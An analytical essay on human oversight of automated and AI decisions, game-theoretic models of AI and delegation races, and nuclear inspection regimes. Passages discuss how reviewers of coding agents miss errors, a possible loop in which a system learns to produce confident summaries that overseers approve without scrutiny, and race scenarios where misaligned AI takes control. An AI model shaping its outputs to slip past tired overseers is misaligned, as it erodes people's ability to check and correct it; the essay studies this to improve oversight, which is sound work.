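A risk score gives the reviewer one number to check, but an AI agent produces plans, reasoning, calls to other software and changes to files faster than anyone can read them. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* adds that fluent explanations make language models' advice seem more credible, and that an agent may carry a mistaken judgement into its later steps.

The recent evidence on such supervision is thinner than the evidence on risk scores. Mitchell and colleagues cite research by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced software developers overseeing coding agents took shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed automated tests. The developers relied on the agent too much when working slightly outside their expertise, for example in an unfamiliar programming language. Mitchell and colleagues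 also cite Sharma and colleagues, who studied real conversations with Claude and found some in which users' beliefs or actions drifted away from reality. The users rated those conversations favourably.

Both findings suggest that people are poor at noticing when they have stopped judging for themselves, but neither measures how many harmful actions a supervisor lets through, which a legislator would need to know. The developers' shortcuts may be sensible, since nobody can read everything and automated tests catch many errors.

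Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their main reason is the loss of practice that Bainbridge described, and they add that the decline could feed on itself:

1. A tired supervisor approves plans that merely sound confident.
2. The developer treats her approvals as evidence of good work and trains the system on them.
3. The system learns to produce confident, simplified summaries that are easy to approve.
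4. These summaries make it still harder for her to notice a problem.

This is plausible because companies train models on human ratings, and people tend to prefer agreeable answers. But Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential loop and don't show that it has happened with agents. A developer could weaken the loop by checking approvals against a separate measure of whether the work was correct.

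They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent needs the user to authorise its actions as it works, and that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. The tools do differ in this way, but whether people will adapt is still unknown, because few have supervised agents for long.

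### How a reviewer can protect a bad system

Ben Green surveyed 41 documents on government algorithms, including laws, bills and official guidance. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some rely on an official's discretion, and others demand "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that, apart from the reviewer's mistakes, these policies do harm by making people comfortable with software they would otherwise reject.

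Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial risk score, when sentencing. The court was worried about the score's errors and biases, so it required a written warning and relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score can improve sentences only by influencing them, so one that never changes a sentence is pointless. This is slightly too simple, because a score might properly change the sentence in close cases and have no effect in others. But the court had no evidence that judges could limit the score's influence to close cases. If the score was too unreliable to use without a judge's corrections, the court should have examined it more closely.

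Green also argues that oversight rules shift blame downwards. A bank's managers choose the software and set how many files an officer reviews and how long each may take, but the officer's name is on the refusal. Green and Chen call such a person a "moral crumple zone", an existing term taken from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Air Canada tried to blame its chatbot and failed, but an organisation with a human reviewer can blame that person more convincingly. Yet the reviewer may feel less responsible than if she had worked alone, because the machine seems to be in charge.

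Green proposes that an agency justify an algorithm in writing and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Written justifications can become a formality, just as signatures can, and a private bank would need a regulator to take the public's place. Still, the proposal rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, which at present can usually assume that its reviewers are effective until somebody proves otherwise.

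### The case for taking people out

If people make software's decisions worse, a law that requires a human decision leads to more mistakes. In the first Green and Chen experiment, participants who saw the model's predictions wrongly classed 14.8% of the harmless defendants as high risk, compared with 10.1% for the model alone. If judges performed like the participants, requiring a human decision would mean 47 more false alarms for every 1,000 harmless defendants, some of whom could be held in jail as a result.

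Some scholars therefore oppose a general right to a human decision. Green cites the legal scholar Aziz Huq's view that such a right may be unwise, and acknowledges evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. Financial law already takes people out of some decisions. For example, American brokers' orders are checked automatically.

However, a prediction is only part of most decisions. A model can estimate that a defendant has a 30% chance of missing court, but somebody has to decide whether that justifies jailing him before trial. Kentucky's judges may have believed the score but wanted to take fewer risks than the policy's designers did, and a more accurate score couldn't settle that disagreement. Green similarly says that individual justice needs human judgement where a decision involves ethics and context.

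A reviewer can also be worth having in case the software malfunctions. Suppose an officer handles 1,000 files a week and normally adds five errors by overruling good advice, but prevents 200 in a week when the software malfunctions. She does more good than harm if it malfunctions more often than about one week in 41. An experiment with a working model measures only the errors she adds, not those she would prevent during a malfunction. Bainbridge's irony makes the calculation less favourable, because an officer who has not seen a malfunction for two years will probably catch far fewer than 200 errors.

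Taking people out of a decision makes most sense where the goal is settled and the organisation quickly discovers its errors, as when a system blocks a mistaken share order. Loan refusals don't meet the second condition, because the bank usually doesn't find out which refusals were wrong.

### Which remedies have been tested

The most encouraging result came from having people judge each case before they saw the model's prediction. In the second Green and Chen experiment, participants who did this achieved 82% of the possible improvement on loans, compared with 68% for those who saw the prediction with the case. On defendants, the figures were 60% and 46%. The racial gap in how much the model moved participants towards higher risk estimates was also smaller, by about four-fifths.

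Some of the benefit came from training, because participants' first guesses were also better than those of people who never saw the model. But the gain in accuracy was small, and participants still did worse than the model alone. The officer must also assess every file herself, so a bank that bought the software to save her time would gain little.

Explanations helped less than many legislators assume. Participants who learned which facts had raised or lowered the prediction were no more accurate than those who saw only the number. In the loan task, those given explanations relied on the model more when it was more accurate, but not in the task about defendants. Green cites studies in which explanations led people to trust wrong advice. An explanation may be more useful to the customer, who knows whether the stated facts about her are true.

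Telling participants the true outcome after each case made them less accurate. Each outcome either happened or did not, and many people responded by guessing nearer to 0% or 100%. Training by feedback can therefore reduce accuracy if it leads people to expect certainty.

Mitchell and colleagues list many other remedies, most of them drawn from research on automation and human attention. Planted mistakes, which airport security already uses, can show when a reviewer has stopped noticing errors. The employer could then give the reviewer a break, a different task or retraining. But one small test gives only a rough estimate. If an officer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%, so the bank would need to test her repeatedly or combine the results of several officers.

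Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers between tasks and having them regularly work without AI. Working unaided addresses the loss of skill that Bainbridge described, while rotation mainly addresses fatigue. They don't report trials showing how much either practice improves supervision of agents, and they call for more research.

A minimum review time, which Green and Chen did not test, would rule out the 20-second approvals that an Israeli officer described, but a reviewer can leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it. A limit on how many files each reviewer handles per day would be harder to evade. If each file needs ten minutes, a bank officer can review about 40 in a seven-hour day, so a bank that assigns her 100 has not given her time to review them all. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that become shorter while the approval rate stays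 the same, but they warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure rather than do the work.

Reviewers in courts and many other high-stakes settings already have the power to refuse, and Green finds that this power alone doesn't improve results. Protecting reviewers from penalties when they refuse would go further. Mitchell and colleagues would also abolish output targets that discourage scrutiny and bar anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it. These proposals are sensible, but Mitchell and colleagues report no trial of them.

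### What a rule must require

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno write that a reviewer needs time, information, incentives and enough mental engagement to contest what the machine proposes. A rule could turn these into conditions that an inspector can examine:

1. The reviewer has relevant evidence that the machine did not produce, and the expertise to assess it.
2. In high-stakes cases, she records her own judgement before she sees the machine's.
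3. Her employer limits her caseload to what she can actually read.
4. She can refuse or delay without losing pay or missing a target, and gains nothing by approving.
5. She regularly does the work without the machine.
6. The organisation tests her with planted errors, reports how many reviewers miss, and compares the results of people and machine together with those of each alone.
7. The organisation remains responsible for mistakes that its choice of software or workload made likely.

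Judging first has the best evidence, although that evidence comes from laypeople. The conditions on caseload and penalties rest mostly on reasoning about how people behave under pressure. Testing matters most because it would show whether the other conditions work in a particular workplace, and could reveal that some are unnecessary.

A legislature should also say what happens when an organisation fails the test. If a bank's officers miss most planted errors, the law could treat its refusals as automated, whoever signs them, much as the CJEU did with SCHUFA's scores. The bank would then have to fix its review process or justify letting the software decide.

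## Why is one country's restraint not enough, and when can a race be avoided?

A legislature can require its country's banks to test their reviewers, but it has no authority over a rival's army. A government that wants people to keep certain military decisions, or decisions about AI research, therefore has to consider what other governments will do. In some situations it should hold back even if nobody else does. In others it will hold back only if it trusts its rivals to do the same, or if any country that cheated would be punished. A small model helps tell these situations apart.

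### Two states and one choice

Suppose two rival states must each decide whether people or AI will control their air defences. If only one delegates control to AI, it gains *a*, because its weapons react faster, and the other loses *b*. Each state that delegates also harms both by *h*, because its system might mistake an exercise for an attack and start a war that neither wants.

If both states leave decisions to people, each gets 0. If only one delegates, it gets *a* − *h* and the other gets −*b* − *h*. If both delegate, neither gains an advantage but either system can fail, so each gets −2*h*. The model leaves out any benefit that remains when both delegate, such as fewer mistakes.

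If its rival keeps people deciding, a state does better by delegating when *a* is greater than *h*. If its rival delegates, it does better by delegating too when *b* is greater than *h*. This gives four kinds of contest:

| *a* | *b* | *h* | Delegating alone | Left behind | Both delegate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −5 | −4 | Prisoner's dilemma: each delegates, whatever the other does |
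| 1 | 5 | 2 | −1 | −7 | −4 | Assurance game: each does what it expects the other to do |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −3 | −4 | Chicken: each delegates only if the other doesn't |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | −1 | −7 | −8 | No race: each keeps people deciding, whatever the other does |

In the prisoner's dilemma, neither state holds back and each ends up with −4, although each would have had 0 if both had held back. A state that holds back alone does even worse, at −5. It loses 3 in security because its weapons are slower. Its restraint removes only half of the shared danger, and it loses another 2 because its rival's system can still start a war by mistake.

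In the assurance game, neither state wants to delegate alone, so trust is enough to prevent a race, though it may take a lot. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q* should hold back only when *q* is above (*b* − *h*)/(*b* − *a*), which is 75% here. A state that is 70% sure its rival will hold back will therefore delegate, even though it would prefer that neither did. If the loss from being left behind were 9 instead of 5, the threshold would rise to almost 88%.

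Mistaken beliefs can also start a race. Suppose one state thinks its rival would gain 3 by delegating alone, when the true figure is 1. It will expect the rival to delegate regardless, so it will delegate too.

When *h* is greater than both *a* and *b*, the race ends even without a treaty. Each state holds back because its own system endangers it more than its rival's advantage does.

### What a cheat must stand to lose

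Two states in a prisoner's dilemma could agree to keep decisions with people, but each would gain *a* − *h* by secretly breaking the agreement. Suppose the other side detects this with probability *p* and can then impose a penalty of *f*. The average penalty for cheating is *pf*, so a state will comply only if *f* is greater than (*a* − *h*)/*p*. With the numbers above, cheating gains 1, so the penalty must be greater than 4 if the chance of detection is 25%, and greater than 20 if it is 5%.

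No court can fine a great power, so the most obvious penalty is for the other state to delegate as well. The cheating state's result would then fall from 1 to −4, a loss of 5, which is just enough to deter it when the chance of detection is 25%. The threat is believable because the betrayed state would rather have −4 than −5. But the betrayed state must respond before the cheating state has used its advantage. A threat to copy faster weapons next month would not deter a state that could use them to win the war in a day.

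*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models competition between AI developers. In the model, developers that ignore safety precautions risk being found out, after which nobody adopts their products and they earn nothing. This market penalty could deter a company that depends on its customers' trust, but not an army, which has no customers.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a harsher penalty, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project by cyberattack or, in the extreme, by bombing its data centres. They argue that this threat already exists and that states should make it clearer and more stable. The threat is better suited to stopping large AI projects, which need data centres, than to limiting delegation, because an army that stops requiring human approval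 to use its existing weapons builds nothing new that a rival could attack. Bombing a data centre could also start the kind of war that limits on delegation are meant to prevent.

### How dangerous must a race be before rivals slow down?

Most of the more detailed models are about how fast competitors develop or deploy AI. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider two firms that can each choose at any moment how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed. Knowledge about safety advances at its own steady rate. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of that knowledge, a disaster can end both firms' profits. Each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

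The outcome depends on how likely a disaster is. Fudenberg and Koh summarise this as an "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing exactly as profitable as it is under the changing rate in the model. They compare it with two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race.
- Between this value and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing (keeping level with safety) are both stable, and both firms would prefer pacing.
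- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is stable, but a contest in which both firms always race is not.

Here *g* is the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed, *α* is how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profit, and *β* is how strongly its rival's progress lowers that profit.

The middle range resembles the assurance game. In one example, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between them. If its rival keeps racing, a firm with a small lead earns 0.3396 in the model's units by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing. It earns only 1.5% less by holding back alone, but a firm that cares only about profit will still race.

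Below the lower cutoff, each firm earns more when both race than when both pace themselves, so the firms aren't in a prisoner's dilemma. The public may still be worse off, since the model includes only the firms' own losses. Firms that also cared about harm to others would slow down at a lower level of risk, and so would a government, to the extent that it cares about its citizens.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much more a common rule achieves than one company's restraint. In its scenario, three competing AI companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that would serve the companies best, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals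 slow down only partway. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the figures illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast.

Gan also separates two reasons companies race. Each wants to win the market, and each bears only part of the danger it creates. Removing the contest for the market first eliminates more than 90% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65% of the difference. In this scenario, then, making victory less valuable would reduce risk more than making each company bear all the danger it creates.

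In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to states deciding whether to develop superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in almost all economically relevant fields. Each state either pauses or races. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which would be a catastrophe for both states. A safe victory is worth 1, and *C* is the harm from losing control. *W* is the winner's advantage, which is 1 if the loser gets nothing, and *σ* measures how uncertain the outcome of the race is.

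For evenly matched states, their formulas give two thresholds for *C*, where *B* is 0.15/*σ*. A mutual pause becomes stable when *C* reaches *W*(1 − e^−*B*)/0.3 − 1. A state will pause even against a rival that races when *C* reaches 0.85*W*(e^*B* − 1)/0.3 − 1.

| Winner's advantage *W* | Uncertainty *σ* | A mutual pause is stable when *C* is at least | Each pauses regardless when *C* is at least |
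|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, two states could sustain a pause if they thought losing control was at least 1.6 times as bad as victory was good. Either would pause alone only if it thought losing control was almost nine times as bad. Trust matters between these two thresholds. More uncertainty about the outcome lowers both thresholds, because cutting corners then does less to secure victory.

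Roussel and colleagues' conclusion that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest follows from their assumptions, but they have weaker evidence that real governments are close to the point where it would be. They cite surveys, open letters and the AI safety institutes that governments founded from 2023 onwards. These show growing concern about losing control, but the model's result depends on how that concern compares with the value of winning, which leaders may also think is rising. In September 2026 President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. The moratorium paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

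### When one side is behind

Rivals are seldom evenly matched. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state with a large lead may pause because it would probably win anyway and doesn't want to risk a catastrophe. The state behind may still race, because it can win only by cutting corners. The leader's caution then makes the race less safe than the leader expected, since the less careful state might win.

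*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn about a dangerous technology and decide at each stage whether to deploy it or wait. A more powerful version is more likely to win the contest, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is weak, the one behind waits, and the danger rises as it catches up. If they are very hostile and the one behind is fairly capable, it deploys despite the risk, and the danger falls as it catches up. An experiment with human participants seems to support the second case, judging by its title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

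A weaker state may be the first to delegate its most dangerous decisions. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating nuclear launches, and suggest that such automation might appeal to states that are falling behind. A state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike has a reason to make sure it can retaliate without them.

Strong states have faced the same choice. According to Stafford and colleagues, President Eisenhower authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, in case a breakdown in communications stopped them from reaching him. He knew that this increased the risk of "something foolish down the chain of command". The officers he delegated to could at least still hesitate, but his reason, that asking for approval might take too long, is now a common argument for delegating to machines.

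### Would knowing more about a rival help?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), one of the earliest formal models of an AI race, gives reason to doubt that openness would prevent races. In the model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned level of capability and chooses a level of precautions from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus precautions wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's precautions.

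If none of the *n* teams knows how capable any team is, including itself, the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), where *μ* is the highest capability a team can have and *e* is the teams' enmity. The chance is zero if *μ* is at least *en*. Enmity is 1 if teams regard a rival's success as no better than a disaster. With *μ* and *e* both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. With two teams and *μ* still at 1, the risk disappears if enmity falls to 0.5.

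But if both teams know each other's capability, the risk rises from 50% to 67%. Armstrong and colleagues warn that such information can be dangerous because a team that sees a close rival takes fewer precautions to stay ahead.

Later models are more favourable to openness. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that when states learn about each other's capabilities, they sometimes discover that they are far apart and compete less. In their model, making this information public is less risky than letting each state know only its own capability, except where a small lead almost guarantees victory. Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder. If firms can hide their progress until they deploy it, a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing may survive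 only if the rival notices soon enough.

These models disagree largely because they let competitors use information differently. Armstrong's teams choose once and can't punish one another, so they can use information about a rival only to decide how hard to race. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to cheating, so information makes their threats effective. An agreement to limit delegation would also depend on threats to punish cheating. Inspections could reveal fairly little about capability, because inspectors would need to know whether people approve attacks, not how accurate the missiles are.

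A modest improvement in the technology's safety can also persuade states to take a risk they would otherwise have avoided. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, both states deploy the most powerful version they can build if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the state that is behind holds back, and above 20% the leader does too. The two-state model gives a similar result. When *a* and *b* are 3 and *h* is 4, both states keep people deciding and each gets 0. If engineers halve the harm to 2, both delegate and each gets −4. Only a much larger improvement would make delegation nearly harmless.

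Fudenberg and Koh find, by contrast, that faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain. The results are compatible because the two models describe different kinds of progress. In Stafford and colleagues' model, progress reduces the danger of a technology that states are already tempted to deploy. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress lets a patient firm advance sooner, so it gives up less by waiting.

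### Authority moves faster than capability

None of these formal models addresses whether a person or a machine should approve a decision. Their conclusions about development speed apply only partly to delegation, because a state can transfer authority much faster than it can improve its technology. A state that falls two years behind in AI research may need years to catch up. But if its weapons can already run with or without human approval, it can match a rival's delegation by changing a setting.

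This makes restraint less risky, because a state can keep people in charge while it waits to see what its rival does. It also makes it easier to abandon restraint suddenly. The rival can remove its own human approvals just as quickly, perhaps at the start of a war, and outsiders may not notice until the weapons fire. A state that relies on responding must therefore be able to survive the first attack.

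AI research is different because delegating it to AI speeds up the research itself. If one country's AI agents can start experiments without approval and another's must wait for it, the gap between the countries may grow every month, and the second country can't close it just by dropping the approval requirement. The models of development speed therefore apply best to the decisions that AI companies make about their own research.

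Governments might even let AI choose between restraint and racing. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 AI models on 1,535 invented dilemmas. In one, a defence minister had to choose between limiting autonomous weapons and speeding up their deployment. Across the prisoner's dilemmas, the models chose the action that was best for both sides 47% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus did so in 98% of cases and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%. In assurance games, where neither side gains by departing alone from the outcome that is best for both, the average was still only 57%.

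The wide range among models suggests that a government's choice of AI adviser could influence whether it races, perhaps without any official noticing. But newer models may behave differently, and choosing an option in a short story isn't the same as advising a minister. The cooperative choice also isn't always good advice, because a state that holds back alone in a prisoner's dilemma gets the worst result.

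### Must a country keep its lead?

Some American politicians and technology executives argue that the United States shouldn't restrain its AI development because China would overtake it. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent people in every cognitive field.

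Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that the case for racing rests on four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it first could dominate the world, it matters greatly who that is, and other countries are racing or soon will be. Supporters of racing add that AGI would bring large benefits, which are better to have early, and that researchers need advanced systems to learn how to make such systems safe. If all of this is true and the danger of racing is moderate, the contest is a prisoner's dilemma, and a country that slows down alone gets the worst result.

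The argument from competition is serious for AI research, where a country that requires human approval could lose its lead. It is much weaker for most other decisions, because a foreign rival gains little or nothing when a country allows only humans to dismiss employees or refuse loans.

A lead can also make restraint easier. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader sometimes pauses while its rival catches up, and in Roussel and colleagues' model, the front-runner is the first to prefer a pause. But a lead helps only if the leader uses it to slow down, and a government that treats every lead as too small will never do so.

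Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing defeats itself, even for the likely winner. Accepting the four assumptions for the sake of argument, they list five ways in which a race could end in catastrophe:

- AI with the wrong goals takes control.
- Whoever controls AGI uses it to dominate others.
- A country starts a war to stop its rival from getting AGI.
- Rapid change causes one institution after another to fail.
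- People gradually lose control of their societies, as Kulveit and colleagues describe.

These dangers rest on different assumptions, so dismissing one is not a reason to dismiss the others. If each had a 5% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be about 23%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest. If it couldn't, winning the race would be less valuable. They prefer cooperation, perhaps combined with carefully designed deterrence.

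Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be justified if the rival is certain to race, and this is the weak point of their case. In the two-state model, a state facing a rival that is certain to delegate should hold back only if *h* is greater than *b*. They reply that the rival's choice isn't certain and that a country can influence it. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If that is right, an American sprint could cause the race it was meant to win. But a government's intentions can change quickly, and Rendall and colleagues stress that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles.

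Neither side is right about every decision, because the gain, the loss and the harm vary from one decision to another. A mistaken nuclear launch would be a catastrophe for the country that launched, and a state whose submarines can retaliate days later loses little by requiring a person's approval. Such a state should keep people in charge of launches whatever its rivals do. A ship's defence against incoming missiles is close to the opposite case, because waiting for approval could mean losing the ship.

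### Can one large market set rules for others?

A country with a large market can sometimes spread its rules without persuading other governments first. In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the "Brussels effect", after the EU's influence on foreign companies. A manufacturer must follow European rules to sell in Europe, and it may follow them everywhere if making two versions of a product costs more than making one. Other governments may then copy the rules, partly because their exporters already comply.

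According to Bradford, this requires a market too valuable for companies to leave, a regulator able and willing to enforce strict rules, and customers who can't easily move elsewhere. Treating that market separately must also be expensive or impractical for companies.

Protections in Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, have spread to other countries, but Brazil dropped the part that limited delegation. In 2018, Microsoft extended the main rights under the GDPR to its customers worldwide. Brazil passed a similar law the same year, which included a right, copied from Europe, to have a person review automated decisions. The government removed the requirement for a human reviewer before the law took effect. Congress tried to restore it in 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the provision, arguing that it would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups.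 Brazilians can still ask for a review, but the law doesn't require a person to carry it out.

Rules about who decides probably spread to other countries less easily than rules about product design. If a supplier has to build in the stop controls that the EU's AI Act requires, it might as well include them in every copy it sells. But a bank can easily use the same software to send proposed loan refusals in Germany to a loan officer and issue refusals elsewhere automatically. Companies can also keep a product out of the regulated market. In July 2024, Meta said it would withhold its forthcoming AI models that handle images as well as text from the EU because it considered European regulation too unpredictable.

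In the terms of the two-state model, losing market access is a penalty for foreign companies, and detection is fairly likely when a company sells its product openly. Armies do not depend on sales in Europe, so losing market access would not deter them even if the AI Act covered military systems, and detection is also less likely. A large market can therefore help limit what foreign companies delegate to AI when they deal with its residents, but it has little influence over foreign armies or companies' research abroad.

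A technologically leading state can offer knowledge as well as market access. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which a state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can hold without outside enforcement because each state gains more by staying in it than by leaving. When technological leadership is very valuable, however, the pact works only if the technological gap between the two states is within a limited range. To discourage states from handing launch decisions to AI, a leader could offer better early-warning data to those that keep people in charge of launching their missiles. The data would give their officers more time to decide, so these states would lose less by keeping people in charge.

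## How do the nuclear and chemical weapons regimes control dual-use technology?

The nuclear and chemical weapons regimes have the strongest inspections of any regimes for dual-use technology. Inspectors can make cheating easier to detect, but both regimes leave the heavier penalties to powerful governments, which often disagree. Under the central bargain of the nuclear regime, states that give up the bomb can get help with nuclear power. Offering early-warning data to states that keep people in charge of launches would resemble that bargain.

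### The Baruch Plan and the treaty that came later

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. Under it, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining, and inspect the rest. Violators would face punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

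The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, in which states would destroy their bombs before any controls began. Neither side would go first, and the plan had stalled by the end of the year. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which discuss this failure. Zaidi and Dafoe blame Cold War tension, fears for sovereignty, secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The order of the steps gave it grounds for suspicion, because Soviet mines would have come under foreign control while the United States still had its bombs. Even after the United States gave them up, its scientists would have known how to build more.

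Baruch's plan would, however, have made violations easy to recognise. No country could have run its own uranium enrichment plant, so any national plant an inspector found would have broken the rules. The treaty that states eventually adopted allows countries to run such plants, so inspectors have to work out what each one is for.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear powers, all of which had tested weapons before 1967, and they are expected to work towards disarmament (Business Today, *Iran moves to fast track exit from Nuclear Non Proliferation Treaty*). All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and the treaty promotes peaceful nuclear energy. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. India, Israel and Pakistan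 never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons.

The treaty's record is better than many people expected. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) notes that President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have ever built them, and South Africa dismantled its own. The treaty is only part of the reason, because some countries also held back under American or Soviet pressure, or because an ally promised to defend them. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

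### Counting uranium and plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that members without nuclear weapons keep their promise. Each of these states declares its nuclear material and the places where it keeps it. Inspectors then audit the material much as an accountant audits a shop's stock:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

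Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. It should have 520 kg left. If inspectors measure 517 kg, 3 kg are missing. The agency treats 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one bomb.

A gap in a plant's plutonium accounts doesn't prove theft, because some material sticks to pipes and no measurement is exact. If a very large plant handled 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1%, 80 kg could disappear without showing up in the accounts, which is enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also seal containers and install cameras.

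International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit more often when a state could turn the material into a weapon more quickly, because the schedule is meant to expose an attempt to build a weapon before it succeeds. A state could make separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium into bomb parts within weeks, so the agency aims to detect a diversion of either within about a month. Low-enriched uranium needs much more work, so the agency allows about a year.

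States accepted these inspections partly because openness protected them. Declassified records cited in *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) show that West German officials feared in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets. But the officials also saw that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany wasn't secretly building a bomb, which would give Moscow less reason to attack.

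### Iraq and North Korea

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found nothing missing. After the Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered that Iraq had run a large secret nuclear weapons programme, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The declared accounts had balanced because most of the secret work used material and equipment that Iraq had never declared.

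The agency responded by looking for what states leave out of their declarations. Its board confirmed in 1992 that inspectors could ask to see undeclared sites, and in 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, an optional further agreement. States that sign it must also report on their uranium mines, nuclear research and manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit more places, usually on 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for microscopic particles that show whether someone has enriched uranium there. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but a state that intends to cheat can decline to sign.

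Inspectors noticed the problem in North Korea early. The country joined the NPT in 1985 but admitted inspectors only in 1992, when it claimed to have separated plutonium just once, producing about 90 grams. Laboratory analysis suggested that it had separated plutonium several times. In 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. It then suspended its withdrawal, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium plants. That deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

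The world therefore had about 13 years' warning, but the Security Council imposed no sanctions until 2006. In the two-state model, Iraq could cheat because detection was unlikely, and North Korea could cheat because the penalty was too weak. Detecting North Korea's cheating helped persuade states to include environmental sampling in the Additional Protocol. The weak penalty has been harder to fix. In 2009 the Security Council declared that a state that leaves the NPT remains responsible for earlier violations, but states still have the same right to leave.

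### Iran in 2026

An Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The agency can't punish violations, so it reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its enrichment and accept extensive inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018, and good verification couldn't save the agreement. Inspectors verified that Iran kept to the limits for a time, but Iran then gradually abandoned them.

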